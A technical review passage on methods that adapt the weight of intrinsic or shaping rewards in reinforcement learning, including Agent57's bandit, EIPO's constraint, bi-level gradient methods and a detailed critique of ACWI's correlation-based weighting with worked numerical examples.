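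NGU also gives each weight its own discount factor, from 0.997 for β = 0 down to 0.99 for the largest weight. Badia and colleagues reasoned that exploratory policies don't need a long horizon because the bonus arrives at almost every step. A lower discount factor also makes endless loops less rewarding, as it did in Klassen's row of four states.

NGU averaged 8,400 points in *Pitfall!*, where no earlier algorithm had scored above zero without human demonstrations or handcrafted features. But it had no bandit and picked a weight uniformly at random at the start of each episode, so it spent as much time on useless weights as on good ones. In *Surround*, it did about as well as a random policy, while R2D2, the simpler agent it was built on, achieved the optimal score.

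*Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) added the bandit, which has 32 arms that each pair a bonus weight with a discount factor. The program chooses an arm at the start of each episode, follows that arm's policy to the end, and scores the arm by the undiscounted task return, excluding the bonus.

The choice follows a variant of the upper confidence bound (UCB) rule. In its classic form, the rule picks the arm j with the highest value of

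m_j + c√(ln k / n_j)

where m_j is the arm's average return, n_j the number of times the program has tried it, k the total number of trials and c a constant. The second term favours arms with few trials. Suppose one weight has averaged 100 points over 100 episodes and another 90 points over 4 episodes, out of 160 in total. With c = 20, their values are about 104.5 and 112.5, so the program tries the second weight again.

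Because the agent improves during training, old returns are misleading. Agent57 counts only the last 160 episodes and chooses an arm at random half the time. Random choices alone give each arm an average of 2.5 trials per window, so a weight that was useless early on is tried again later.

Agent57 was the first agent to beat the standard human score on all 57 games in the Atari benchmark. R2D2 had managed 52 and MuZero, a planning agent, 51. The bandit cannot take all the credit, because Badia and colleagues also widened the range of discount factors, trained on longer stretches of experience, and changed how the agent stores its value estimates. Instead of one network for the combined return, Agent57 has one for the task return and one for the intrinsic return, and adds them up:

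Q = Q_task + β_j Q_bonus

This made training stable over a much larger range of bonus sizes. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022), which builds on Agent57, adds that the separation can help where the intrinsic reward is poorly aligned with the task.

Using a bandit to set the weight has two weaknesses. Before the first success, every arm returns zero, so the scores give no information about which weight explores best, and the program tries them all about equally, as NGU does. The bandit also scores each arm by the return of its own episodes, although an exploratory policy may help most by providing experience for the other policies. A policy that discovers a new room but dies there gets a low score, even if the β = 0 policy later learns from that discovery. Frequent random choices reduce this problem but use many episodes on poor arms.

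The same method can also choose which bonus to use. In *Automatic Intrinsic Reward Shaping for Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), each arm is a different intrinsic reward function, and the program can also choose to use none. The paper's reason is that a bonus for large changes of state may suit early training, when the agent needs varied experience, but may disturb a good policy later. If a single policy trains on each choice in turn, though, its return partly reflects what it learned from earlier bonuses, so the latest bonus may get credit or blame for their effects.

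### Making task return a constraint

Chen and colleagues take a different approach in Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO). The agent maximises the combined return, but it must also earn as much task return as the best policy for the task alone. Writing J_task and J_bonus for the expected discounted sums of task rewards and bonuses, the problem is to

maximise J_task(π_mix) + βJ_bonus(π_mix)
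subject to J_task(π_mix) − max J_task(π_task) = 0

Here π_mix is the policy trained with the bonus and π_task is the policy trained without it. No policy can exceed the maximum task return, so the equality is the same as requiring that the task return not fall below that maximum. The agent may then choose the policy with the largest bonus among those that are best for the task.

The difficulty is that nobody knows the maximum during training. EIPO therefore uses a Lagrangian, a standard method that replaces a constraint with a penalty and adjusts the size of the penalty. The penalty rate is a number α ≥ 0, and the problem becomes

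min over α of max over π_mix of
J_task(π_mix) + βJ_bonus(π_mix) + α[J_task(π_mix) − max J_task(π_task)]

Collecting the terms that depend on π_mix gives a reward of (1 + α)R + βF at each step. Dividing by 1 + α does not change which policy is best, so the effective shaping weight for the mixed policy is β/(1 + α). Since α can't be negative, this weight is at most β, which it reaches at α = 0. At α = 9 it is a tenth of β.

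EIPO trains the two policies in alternating stages:

1. The mixed policy acts, and the task-only policy learns from the data.
2. Once that stops producing improvements, the task-only policy acts and the mixed policy learns from the data.
3. When the mixed policy stops improving, the program updates α and returns to the first stage.

The update is

α ← α − κ[J_task(π_mix) − J_task(π_task)]

where κ is a step size. Suppose the mixed policy earns a task return of 80 and the task-only policy earns 100. With κ = 0.01, α rises by 0.2. If it was 1, the effective weight falls from 0.50β to about 0.45β. If the mixed policy had been ahead, α would have fallen and the bonus would have gained weight.

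Each policy learns from data that the other collected, so EIPO does not need to collect separate data for both at every update. This is reliable only while the two policies behave similarly. EIPO therefore discourages large differences between them using the clipping rule from proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common policy-gradient algorithm.

In practice, the mixed policy has to match the task-only policy's current performance rather than the true maximum. If neither policy has found any reward, the difference is zero and α doesn't change, so the agent keeps exploring. If the task-only policy has settled on a mediocre strategy, the mixed policy only has to do as well as that strategy. The task-only policy learns from the mixed policy's discoveries, which can later raise the return that the mixed policy has to match, but it isn't guaranteed to reach the maximum.

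Chen and colleagues first tested EIPO in a small maze with a reward at the top and a corridor at the bottom, where objects appeared in new places every episode. The objects kept the RND bonus high, so agents with a fixed weight were drawn to the corridor and did worse than agents with no bonus. EIPO outperformed both. Its α fell for about the first 500,000 steps, levelled off as the agent found the reward, and rose after about a million steps, which shifted the emphasis from exploring to collecting the reward.

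On the 61 Atari games, EIPO with an RND bonus had a 0.65 probability of improvement over training on the task reward alone (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.67), compared with 0.49 for RND at a fixed weight. Part of this gain comes from rescaling the task rewards, which also helped the fixed-weight agents slightly. EIPO had a 0.59 probability of improvement over a version of RND whose weight declined on a fixed schedule. In the smaller set of games, it outperformed RND even when Chen and colleagues tuned RND's weight for each game. This suggests that changing the weight within a run matters, since otherwise a well-tuned constant would have done as well. In most games α rose over time, but in some, such as *Carnival*, it fell late in training and the score jumped.

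Another comparison separates the effect of the constraint from the effect of using two policies. Decoupled-RND also trains a task-only policy and a mixed policy and keeps them similar, but it doesn't constrain task return. It did no better than a fixed weight with rescaled task rewards when both were compared with training on the task reward alone.

The evidence is weaker for hard exploration. In the games where RND beats training without a bonus, EIPO averaged 436 on a scale relative to PPO, and the fixed weight with rescaled task rewards averaged 427. Both confidence intervals run from about 100 or less to more than 850. EIPO's clearest benefit was therefore keeping the bonus from hurting performance in games where the agent didn't need it, without an obvious loss in games where it did.

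EIPO still requires some tuning. For their experiments, Chen and colleagues chose a β that gave good results across games, and the designer also has to set the initial α and the step size. The gains were less consistent when they kept the same settings but replaced the RND bonus with an ICM bonus. They could not tell whether ICM was a worse bonus or the settings did not suit it.

### A gradient for the weight

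Bandits and EIPO compare returns the agent has already obtained. One can also calculate how a small change in β would affect the task return after the agent's next update. The simplest case has a single weight and a single update.

Let θ be the policy's parameters and η the size of the update. Training on the combined reward moves the policy to

θ' = θ + η[∇J_task(θ) + β∇J_bonus(θ)]

Raising β slightly shifts θ' in the direction of η∇J_bonus(θ). By the chain rule, the task return of the updated policy then changes at the rate

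dJ_task(θ')/dβ = η∇J_task(θ') · ∇J_bonus(θ)

The dot product multiplies the two gradients component by component and adds the results. It is positive when the gradients point in broadly the same direction and negative when they point in broadly opposite directions. The weight should therefore rise when the bonus pushes the policy toward higher task return and fall when it pushes the policy toward lower return.

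For example, if a policy has two parameters, the task gradient is (3, 0) and η = 0.1, then a bonus gradient of (2, 2) gives a derivative of 0.1 × 6 = 0.6, so β should rise. A bonus gradient of (−1, 4) gives −0.3, so β should fall. Its larger component, 4, makes no difference to the task because the task gradient is zero in that direction, but the −1 lowers task return.

This rule has a useful property when training on the combined reward has come to rest. The update is then zero, which means that ∇J_task(θ) = −β∇J_bonus(θ). Substituting this into the derivative gives

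dJ_task/dβ = −ηβ|∇J_bonus(θ)|²

This is negative whenever β is positive and the bonus still affects the policy. The weight therefore falls when the bonus keeps the agent from a policy that is better for the task, and the agent can then move towards that policy.

The rule does not correct every bad policy. For example, a bicycle may settle into riding in circles, where no small change in its steering affects either the bonus or the chance of reaching the goal. Both gradients are then zero, and so is the derivative. The rule therefore does not reduce the bonus, even though a human observer can see that it caused the problem.

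Sparse rewards cause a similar problem at the start of training. Until the first success, the estimated task gradient is zero for any β, so the one-step rule leaves the weight at its initial value when the agent depends most on the bonus.

Once the agent has found some reward, the rule can lower β too early. Suppose an agent has learned to pick up a coin worth 1 near its starting point, while a chest worth 100 lies at the end of a long corridor. A novelty bonus draws it into the corridor, and on its first trips it misses the coin without reaching the chest. The two gradients point in conflicting directions, so β falls, and the agent may stop exploring before it finds the chest. Calculating the effect of β over several updates would help, but the calculation then has to track that effect through all of them.

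Noise adds a bias if the program estimates both gradients from the same episodes. When an episode has both a high task return and a large bonus, both estimates favour the actions taken in it, so the two gradients seem to agree even if the episode had both only by chance. The formula avoids this bias because it evaluates the task gradient at θ', for which the program can collect new episodes after the update.

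### From a weight to a whole reward function

Methods that use this kind of gradient solve a bi-level problem. At the lower level, the policy maximises the shaped reward. At the upper level, the program changes the shaping so that the resulting policy earns a higher task return.

Bahrpeyma traces the approach to Sorg and colleagues (2010), who used gradient ascent to adjust a reward function's parameters while the agent was running, and proved that the procedure converges. They let the designer choose whatever reward most improves the performance of an agent with limited abilities. The true reward may not be the best choice for such an agent. For example, a planner that looks only three steps ahead cannot see a reward ten steps away, but it can follow a bonus that leads there. According to *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019), their agent chose its actions by tree search rather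 than with a trained policy network. Bahrpeyma classes the method as reward replacement, so the convergence proof does not show whether an added bonus leaves the best policy unchanged.

Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, applied the idea to policy networks. Their algorithm, LIRPG, learns an entire intrinsic reward function instead of a weight for an existing one. The chain rule works in the same way, with the reward network's parameters in place of β. LIRPG improved learning in all 15 Atari games they tried and in four of five simulated robot tasks with delayed rewards. The comparison is fairly clean because the agents with and without LIRPG used the same settings, but Zheng and colleagues said that more work was needed to understand when the method helps.

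A method that invents its own bonus does not use what the designer knows. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, start from a shaping term f that a person has supplied, and learn how far to trust it in each situation. The policy trains on

R + z(s, a)f(s, a)

where z is a network that outputs a weight for every state and action. The upper level adjusts z to increase the sum of task rewards alone. A bonus can thus have a large weight in one part of the task and none in another.

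Their motivation was that people often translate good knowledge into bad reward values, and they tested the method with both helpful and harmful shaping terms. According to Bahrpeyma, it exploited the useful terms, learned to ignore the harmful ones, and turned some unhelpful terms into useful ones. A negative weight can do this. In the reversed version of Klassen's row, a weight of −1 turns the bonus for moving away from the goal into a bonus for approaching it.

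The same flexibility removes any guarantee that f had. Even if f is potential-based, a weight that differs between states can create a loop that yields net shaping reward, as the example with weights of 2 and 0.5 showed. The upper level would lower the weights if the loop reduced the measured task return, but this correction comes after the fact and depends on a gradient that may be zero.

In *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (2023), Gupta and colleagues let the program change more than the bonus. One form of their learned reward is

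r = f(s, a) + φ_2 R + φ_3 r_aux

where r_aux is the designer's bonus, φ_2 and φ_3 are learned weights, and f is a learned correction for each state and action. The upper level judges the result by the original task reward and adds a regularisation term. If φ_2 fell to zero, the policy would no longer train directly on the task reward at all, and only the upper level would tie it to the task.

Bahrpeyma reports that Gupta and colleagues also found settings where potential-based shaping substantially impaired performance. Measuring task return at the upper level can reveal this impairment if it is large enough to stand out from the noise, but invariance theorems cannot.

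These methods take more computation than a bandit because the program has to differentiate through the policy's updates or approximate the result. ACWI avoids this by using a correlation between bonus and return. Some researchers have replaced the upper level with a second learner. Mguni and colleagues (2023) set up a game between a player that shapes the reward and a player that chooses the actions, and proved that it converges under certain assumptions. Ma and colleagues (2024) used a reward agent that observes the policy agent and learns to supply bonuses that increase the policy agent's task return. They found faster and more stable learning on robot-control tasks with sparse rewards, but did not prove that the pair of agents converges.

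A more recent method, Reward Training Wheels (Wang and colleagues, 2025), uses a teacher that adjusts the weights of several auxiliary rewards as the student's abilities change. Bahrpeyma reports improvements over handmade rewards in simulated navigation and on a physical vehicle driving off-road. The physical test is notable because most evidence for return-driven weights comes from games, gridworlds and simulated robots.

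### Judging the weight by a whole training run

The one-step gradient undervalues exploration that pays off much later. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* instead chooses the intrinsic reward based on the agent's return over a whole lifetime of many episodes. A bonus that lowers the return in early episodes can then still score well if what the agent discovers raises later returns enough to offset the loss.

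Calculating a gradient through a whole lifetime takes a lot of compute, so Ziki used evolution strategies, which need only the final score of each training run, to train a small recurrent network, which has a memory of earlier inputs. At every step, the network receives the task reward, the intrinsic reward and the agent's action, and outputs a weight between 0 and 1.

To improve this network, the program adds a random change to its parameters to make one variant and subtracts the same change to make another. Each variant sets the weights for a new agent, and both agents train on the same task from the same starting parameters. The variant whose agent collects more task reward over the whole run scores 1, and the other scores 0. The program repeats this with many random changes and moves the network's parameters towards the variants that scored 1. Each agent trains for 5 million steps, so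 one comparison takes 10 million.

Ziki trained the weight network on the two tasks from the fixed-weight experiment, the empty room and the locked door, and tested it on two others. In the first test, the agent had to fetch a key, open a door and walk to a goal, on grids of four sizes. The learned weights beat two curiosity methods and PPO without a bonus, even though Ziki had tuned the curiosity methods' fixed weights separately for each grid. In the second test, the agent had to open a door and pick up an object behind it, and the learned weights gave an average return of 0.284, roughly a hundred times that of the other methods.

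That factor of a hundred mostly reflects how poorly the alternatives did. The best possible return is close to 1, so an average of 0.284 is far from solving the task. The tuned curiosity methods did not significantly beat PPO in either test, and Ziki suspects they needed more than 5 million steps.

The network needed the agent's actions as input. A version given only the rewards averaged zero on the object task and 0.012 on the key-and-goal grids, where the full version averaged 0.533. Ziki's explanation is that sequences of actions, such as opening a door and then moving forward, indicate what kind of situation the agent is in. In the smallest grid, the network did give larger weights at the door than on ordinary floor, with averages in one agent's run of up to 0.08 at the door and 0.03 on the floor. The pattern did not appear consistently in the other tests, so the explanation remains a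 hypothesis.

This approach is worthwhile only if the designer can reuse the weight network on many tasks, because training it takes far more runs than tuning one weight. Ziki's network requires all tasks to have the same set of actions, so it can't be moved between robots with different joints, for instance. There was also no systematic way to choose the training tasks.

Scoring weights by total reward over a training run favours those that help the agent learn early, which may not be the ones that lead to the best final policy. Suppose one weight brings the agent to a return of 0.8 after 1 million steps and keeps it there, while another brings it to 0.9 after 2 million. If the return is zero before those points, the first weight averages 0.64 over 5 million steps and the second 0.54, although the second ends with a better agent.

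### Adapting to return without changing the best policy

All these methods can detect that a bonus is hurting performance, but they do not prove that the best policy for the combined reward is also best for the task. To look for methods that do both, Bahrpeyma sorted 21 entries for methods that add an adaptive term to the task reward by what drives the adaptation and by what guarantee has survived scrutiny. Six preserve the best policy exactly, and all six adapt to the agent's accumulated experience, such as its value estimates or visit counts. Another six, including the methods of Zheng et al., Hu et al. and Gupta et al., adapt to measured task performance, and none of them has an exact guarantee.

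Bahrpeyma stresses that this is an observation about the methods he selected, not a theorem. His six return-driven entries do not include EIPO, Agent57 or the bandit that chooses among bonuses. EIPO states the desired result as a constraint but enforces it only approximately, relative to a policy that is still learning. ADOPS comes close to filling the gap, since it preserves the best policy under its assumptions and relies on estimates of task return, but Bahrpeyma classifies it as experience-driven.

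No method in Bahrpeyma's set both selects the shaping by measured return and requires it to be potential-based. He suggests a plausible reason, which is that selecting whatever shaping raises the return does nothing to make the term potential-based. A designer could meet both requirements by letting the program learn only the potential, or a weight inside it, since the term then stays potential-based whatever the source of the information. *VLM-guided potentials*, a 2026 preprint by Müller and Kudenko, learns a potential this way from the preferences of a vision-language model, but it does not adapt to task return. Bahrpeyma has not verified its claim to preserve the best policy.

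A bandit can use task return to set the weight without changing the ranking of policies. Suppose it chooses a weight w at the start of each episode, keeps it fixed until the episode ends, and applies it to a potential-based term whose potential Φ is zero in the final state. The discounted bonuses in that episode then add up to −wΦ(s_0), which the agent's actions cannot change because w and s_0 are both set before it acts. Every weight therefore gives the same ranking of policies, and the bandit can search for the one that makes learning fastest.

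However, this works only for terms that have a potential. The value network would also need w as an input, as in Agent57, because the returns it estimates change with the weight. For novelty and curiosity bonuses in their usual form, the designer still has to choose between a correction that preserves the best policy and a weight that responds to the measured return.

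## Setting the weight from the correlation between bonus and return

ACWI avoids the expensive calculations of bi-level methods by adjusting its weights so that large bonuses tend to come before high task returns.

Nguyen and Nguyen also wanted the weight to vary between states. Two states can give similar curiosity bonuses even though exploring from one often leads to success and exploring from the other does not. EIPO or a bandit would give both states the same weight.

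### How ACWI works

The agent trains on the reward

r = R + αβ(s)I⁺

where I⁺ is a processed curiosity bonus from ICM, β(s) is the output of a small weight network, and α is a constant that sets the overall size of the bonus. Each round of training has six steps:

1. The agent collects a batch of experience with its current policy.
2. The program trains ICM on the batch and computes the raw bonus I for each step.
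3. It standardises the raw bonuses, subtracting the batch mean μ and dividing by the standard deviation σ, and replaces negative results with zero: I⁺ = max(0, (I − μ)/σ).
4. It computes the task return G from each step to the end of the episode.
5. It updates the weight network once, with the policy held fixed.
6. It recomputes the rewards with the new weights and trains the policy on them with four passes of PPO.

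The update in step 5 reduces the loss

L = −corr(β(s)I⁺, G) + λ · mean[(log β(s) − log β_0)²]

The first term of the loss is the negative Pearson correlation between weighted bonuses and task returns, so minimising it raises the correlation. The second term, the anchor, penalises weights for moving away from the reference value β_0. In the experiments, β_0 was 1, and λ and α were both 0.001. The network outputs log β, and the program keeps β between 0.1 and 2.

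Nguyen and Nguyen defend this design mainly on practical grounds. The weight network is small, takes one gradient step per round, and doesn't need the second-order gradients that come from differentiating through policy updates. When the correlation carries no information, the anchor holds β near 1 and the agent trains as it would with a fixed weight. They used ICM and PPO, but the loss doesn't depend on either.

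The published description leaves unclear whether the value network, which estimates expected returns, learns from the bonuses. The text says it learns from the combined reward, but the formula for its loss contains only the task return. The difference affects how far ahead the agent looks for bonuses. With the paper's settings, γ = 0.99 and a smoothing parameter of 0.95 for the advantage estimates, a bonus 50 steps ahead would keep about 5% of its full weight if the value network ignored bonuses, compared with 61% under discounting alone. Anyone reproducing the results has to choose between the two versions.

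### What standardising does to a curiosity bonus

Curiosity bonuses normally fade as the agent's predictions improve, but the standardisation in step 3 removes this effect. Suppose four steps have prediction errors of 0.5, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1. Their mean is 0.3 and their standard deviation is 0.14, so the processed bonuses are 1.41, 0, 0 and 0. If the errors later fall a hundredfold, to 0.005, 0.003, 0.003 and 0.001, the processed bonuses are still 1.41, 0, 0 and 0. The agent therefore always receives a bonus for the most surprising steps in the current batch, even if none of them is very surprising.

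This fits Nguyen and Nguyen's observation that the intrinsic reward stayed roughly constant throughout training with a fixed weight but gradually fell under ACWI. The fall must then come largely from β. Because β can't go below 0.1, the bonus never disappears.

It also complicates the comparison between ACWI and the fixed-weight agents. The fixed-weight agents apparently had a bonus that didn't fade, whereas curiosity methods usually rely on fading to shift the agent's attention to the task. Part of ACWI's advantage may come from its shrinking bonus rather than from the correlation. The paper doesn't include a run in which β followed a preset schedule from 1 to 0.1, which would help separate the two effects.

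Standardising also limits how much the bonus can distort the task. The standardised values average zero, so their positive part can't average more than 0.5. Even with β at its ceiling of 2 everywhere, the agent earns at most 0.001 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.001 per step on average. At γ = 0.99, collecting that forever is worth 0.1, which is less than the discounted value of a success worth 1 that comes within about 230 steps. With such a small α, the experiments on the shorter tasks provide little evidence about whether ACWI can keep a large bonus from changing the best policy.

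A small bonus can still determine everything the agent learns early on. PPO, as used here, rescales the advantages in each batch to have a standard deviation of 1. Before the first success, all of the advantages come from bonuses, so rescaling cancels any constant that multiplies them (provided the value network's estimates scale in the same way). A weight of 0.1 in every state then produces the same policy updates as a weight of 2. Only differences in weight between states matter at this stage, and the program can't yet learn them from the correlation loss.

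### A batch of four transitions

To see how the loss changes the weights, suppose a batch has four transitions, two from a failed episode and two from a successful one. The bonuses are round numbers to keep the arithmetic easy.

| Transition | Bonus | Task return | Weighted bonus, all β = 1 | New β | New weighted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
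| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

With equal weights, the correlation is −0.71, because the largest bonus came before a failure and the smallest before a success. Lowering the first two weights to the minimum and raising the third to the maximum brings the correlation to +0.51. A single step of the weight network would move the weights only slightly in this direction.

The fourth transition has no bonus, so its weight has no effect on the correlation. Even if the first two weights could fall to zero, the correlation would reach only 0.58, because the fourth transition is one of the two successful ones and would still have no bonus.

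Doubling every β leaves both correlations almost exactly unchanged, since it doubles both the weighted bonuses and their standard deviation. The match is very slightly inexact because the program adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero. The correlation therefore determines only the relative sizes of the weights. In ACWI, their overall level comes from the anchor, the upper and lower bounds, and α, all of which the designer sets by hand.

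Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, addressed the same limitation with a second step. They wanted the weighted sum of several racing rewards to match a reference reward that had produced a good driver. They first adjusted the weights to maximise the correlation between the two, then multiplied all the weights by a constant chosen to minimise the squared difference. ACWI has no such reference, because a curiosity bonus isn't supposed to equal the task return.

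Even in simple supervised learning, correlation alone does not determine the best weight. *An Analytical Theory of Auxiliary Learning* (2026) studies networks that learn a main task together with an auxiliary one, in one version with weights 1 − β and β. If the two tasks are identical, the best β is 1/2, because each task has its own noise and using both averages some of it out. If they differ, the best β depends on more than how closely they are related, because raising β also slows learning on the main task, which can itself be helpful.

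### Results on five MiniGrid tasks

Nguyen and Nguyen tested ACWI on five MiniGrid tasks. In DoorKey-8x8, the agent fetches a key and opens a door on the way to a goal. In RedBlueDoors-8x8, it opens a red door and then a blue one. In UnlockPickup, it unlocks a door and picks up a box in the next room. KeyCorridorS3R3 has several rooms with keys and locked doors, and often takes more than 200 steps. Empty-16x16 is a large empty room with a goal square.

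The experiments compared ACWI with PPO without a bonus and with PPO plus an ICM bonus at fixed weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1 and 2, which span the same range as ACWI's learned weights. Every method had the same network architecture and training settings, and the results are averages over five random seeds.

ACWI matched or beat the other methods on the first four tasks. It learned faster early on, and its results varied less between seeds. The best fixed weight was sometimes competitive, but it differed from task to task. Nguyen and Nguyen therefore present ACWI as a way to learn faster and more reliably without tuning β for each task, not as a way to reach a higher final score.

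Maps of where the agents went early in training support a limited version of this claim. Agents trained with PPO alone stayed near their starting point. Those trained with ACWI or the best fixed weight covered most of the environment, with only subtle differences between the two, so ACWI's advantage over a well-chosen fixed weight is unlikely to come from much wider exploration before the first successes.

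On Empty-16x16, ACWI had no clear advantage, and its weights stayed close to 1 throughout training. Nguyen and Nguyen attribute this to extreme sparsity. If every return in a batch is zero, the correlation is zero whatever the weights are, and only the anchor acts on β. This explains why the weights stayed close to 1 before the first success. But all five tasks give a reward only at the end, so sparsity alone doesn't distinguish Empty-16x16 from the other four.

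It also doesn't explain why the weights didn't change after the agent started succeeding. At that point, returns vary with the distance to the goal, and raising β near the goal could lower the loss. The weights possibly stayed the same because the agent sees only part of the room from its own point of view. Much of an empty room looks the same, so the weight network may be unable to distinguish states near the goal from states far away. In the other tasks, keys and doors make each stage look different.

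The paper doesn't compare ACWI with EIPO or AIRS (the bandit that chooses among several intrinsic rewards), although it discusses both as attempts at the same problem. It doesn't test ACWI without the anchor, so it's unclear how much of the stability comes from that penalty. The experiments use only ICM as the bonus, so it's also unclear how ACWI would compare with a stronger one. *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared ICM with three other intrinsic rewards on MiniGrid and found that simple state counts explored best when observations were low-dimensional.

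Nguyen and Nguyen leave theoretical guarantees to future work. Because the weights range from 0.1 to 2, the same surprise can produce a bonus 20 times as large in one state as in another. Such differences can create loops that the agent repeats to collect the bonus, and nothing in the loss prevents them.

### Why the weight falls late in training

In DoorKey and RedBlueDoors, the weights started close together, spread into several groups, and then collapsed into narrow peaks near the floor of 0.1. Nguyen and Nguyen take this to mean that exploration becomes less useful as the policy improves. A weight could sensibly reflect that, but their interpretation doesn't follow from the loss.

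Suppose every weight in a batch is 0.1. The correlation is the same as if every weight were 1, but the anchor adds a penalty of 0.001 × (log 0.1)², or about 0.005, compared with zero at β = 1. The loss is therefore lower with all the weights at 1, and lowering them together from there would not reduce it.

A higher success rate doesn't change this, because the loss also standardises the task returns. Returns of 0.90, 0.92 and 0.94 affect it in the same way as returns of 0, 0.5 and 1. Even when an agent always succeeds, its returns vary with its distance from the goal, and minimising the loss still adjusts β to match those differences.

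The bounds offer a partial explanation. A weight starts at 1 and can rise only to the ceiling of 2, but it can fall to the floor of 0.1. Once the weights in high-return states are at 2, the program can increase the contrast only by lowering the others. This happens in the four-transition example, where two weights end at the floor and one at the ceiling, and the geometric mean falls from 1 to 0.38. If high-return states with a bonus are rare, most weights could end at the floor this way. But some should then remain at the ceiling, and Nguyen and Nguyen don't mention any such weights when they describe the collapse toward low values.

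Other causes are possible. The network shares its parameters across all states, so lowering β in some states can lower it in others. Also, one gradient step per round may never bring the loss to its minimum. Training with wider or symmetrical bounds, such as 0.1 to 10, would test whether the bounds are the cause.

A designer who wants guidance to fade with success can write that into the formula. *PGPO* (2026), a method for training agents on tasks with many turns, gives its extra guidance the weight

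w = β(1 − p)^k

where p is the share of sampled attempts at the task that succeed and k controls how fast the weight falls. With k = 1, a task that the agent completes in 8 of 10 attempts gets a fifth of the full weight. With k = 2, it gets a twenty-fifth. The weight is highest when every attempt fails, which is when ACWI's correlation gives no information.

This formula doesn't measure whether the guidance helps, so a harmful term that holds the success rate at zero keeps its full weight. ACWI can in principle lower the weight of a bonus that correlates with failure, but only once there are both failures and successes to compare.

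### When correlation is not usefulness

Some evidence suggests that curiosity and task reward go together. Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020), in *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, recorded about two billion steps from 26 combinations of agents and environments in three Atari games and *Minecraft*, then calculated each agent's scores on three intrinsic objectives. Across the combinations, the correlation with task reward was 0.54 for the variety of what the agent saw, 0.49 for how much its experience revealed about the environment, and 0.41 for its control over what it saw next.

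These correlations are across the whole lifetimes of different agents, including ones that acted at random or did nothing. The do-nothing agents scored lowest on every objective, which tends to push the correlations up. ACWI compares individual steps of one agent, where a correlation can have other causes.

One of these is closeness to the reward, because discounting makes the task return higher near the goal. Suppose an agent in DoorKey is 30 steps from the goal at the start and 8 steps away once it is through the door. At γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 gives a return of 0.74 at the start and 0.92 just past the door. States beyond the door also appear mostly in episodes that succeed. The loss therefore tends to raise the weight β after the door, but Nguyen and Nguyen say the weight should be high during the search for the key and lower once the door is open.

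Their plots of the learned weights don't show which of these happened. They compressed the network's internal representation of each DoorKey state into two dimensions and coloured the points by β. High and low weights formed separate clusters, and neighbouring points had similar weights, so the network had learned some structure. But they don't report which clusters contain states before the door and which contain states after it, and the two dimensions capture only 23.7% of the variation between states.

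A weight that rises near the goal can help, because it draws the agent back to areas from which it has succeeded before. This is what Nguyen and Nguyen mean by steering exploration toward relevant parts of the task. But early stages then get less weight. In a task like KeyCorridor, the agent may most need help finding the first key, which is far from the reward.

The correlation can also depend on how easy a situation is. Suppose an agent makes one decision in each of 20 episodes. Ten episodes start in an easy room, where every move succeeds, and ten start in a hard room. In the hard room, the agent tries an unfamiliar move five times and succeeds twice, while the familiar move fails all five times.

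A bonus for being in the easy room has a correlation of +0.82 with the return, but it does not help the agent learn. The agent receives it for every action in that room, so it cancels out when the program compares an action's return with the expected return. A bonus for the unfamiliar move in the hard room does help, because that move is the only way to succeed there. Its correlation with the return is +0.50 within the hard room but −0.24 across both rooms, because even the better move in the hard room does worse than any move in the easy one.

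If ICM gives both bonuses, the program can raise the correlation by increasing β in the easy room and reducing it in the hard room. The agent then has less incentive to explore the hard room, the only place where exploration would help.

Research on credit assignment, the problem of working out which actions caused a reward, deals with a similar confusion. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that policy-gradient methods credit an action with whatever rewards come after it, even though external factors may have caused them. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) says that work aims to separate the agent's skill from its luck.

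Treating correlation as causation mostly just slows policy-gradient methods down. *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that they still reach the best policy in the limit, but it may take a long time. With enough data, lucky and unlucky outcomes even out across the actions in a state. But ACWI's correlation compares different states, so the easy room keeps its advantage however many episodes the agent collects.

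*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) lists several properties a good method should have. The first is that actions with no causal effect on the outcome receive no credit. A similar rule for bonuses would rule out rewarding the agent for being in the easy room.

ACWI would follow this rule more closely if it replaced the task return with the return minus the expected return from that state. In the easy room, this difference is always zero. In the hard room, where the agent succeeds in 2 of 10 episodes, it is +0.8 for a success and −0.2 for a failure. The correlation for the easy-room bonus is then zero, and for the unfamiliar move it rises from −0.24 to +0.41. This change requires a value network that estimates the task return alone, as the published loss formula describes. The network's estimates would be poor early in training. Nguyen and Nguyen did not test this variant.

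Subtracting the expected return doesn't help with discoveries that raise the return in later episodes. ACWI undervalues these, as a bandit does, because it counts task return only until the end of the current episode. In the first batches with any successes, this could lower β along the route the agent should learn.

The estimates are also noisy when there are few episodes. If the true correlation is zero, a correlation measured on N independent samples is typically off by about 1/√N. Steps from the same episode share its outcome, so with 2,000 steps from 20 episodes, the error could be closer to 0.22 than to the 0.02 that 2,000 independent steps would give. Bahrpeyma describes a method, self-adaptive shaping, that accounts for this kind of uncertainty by drawing its estimate of a success rate at random from a distribution that is wide when there are few data and narrows as they accumulate.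 This keeps early estimates from locking in one pattern of shaping.

### Other methods that use correlation

Ma and colleagues directly tested weights chosen by correlation. They took reward functions from two runs that had produced poor drivers and adjusted only the weights until the total correlated almost perfectly with the reference reward. They then trained new agents from scratch. Reweighting could improve performance, but in one of the two cases it did so only partly, as the new agent finished in better positions than before but collided with other cars more often than expected from the reference reward. They had measured the correlation on laps driven by earlier versions of one agent, and the new agent could drive differently. This problem arises whenever an agent optimises a correlated measure.

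*CARINOX* (2025), a paper on image generation, combines several scores of how well an image matches its description. In one experiment, each score's weight was proportional to its correlation with human judgements for that type of description. The results were only marginally different from those with equal weights, so the method uses equal weights by default.

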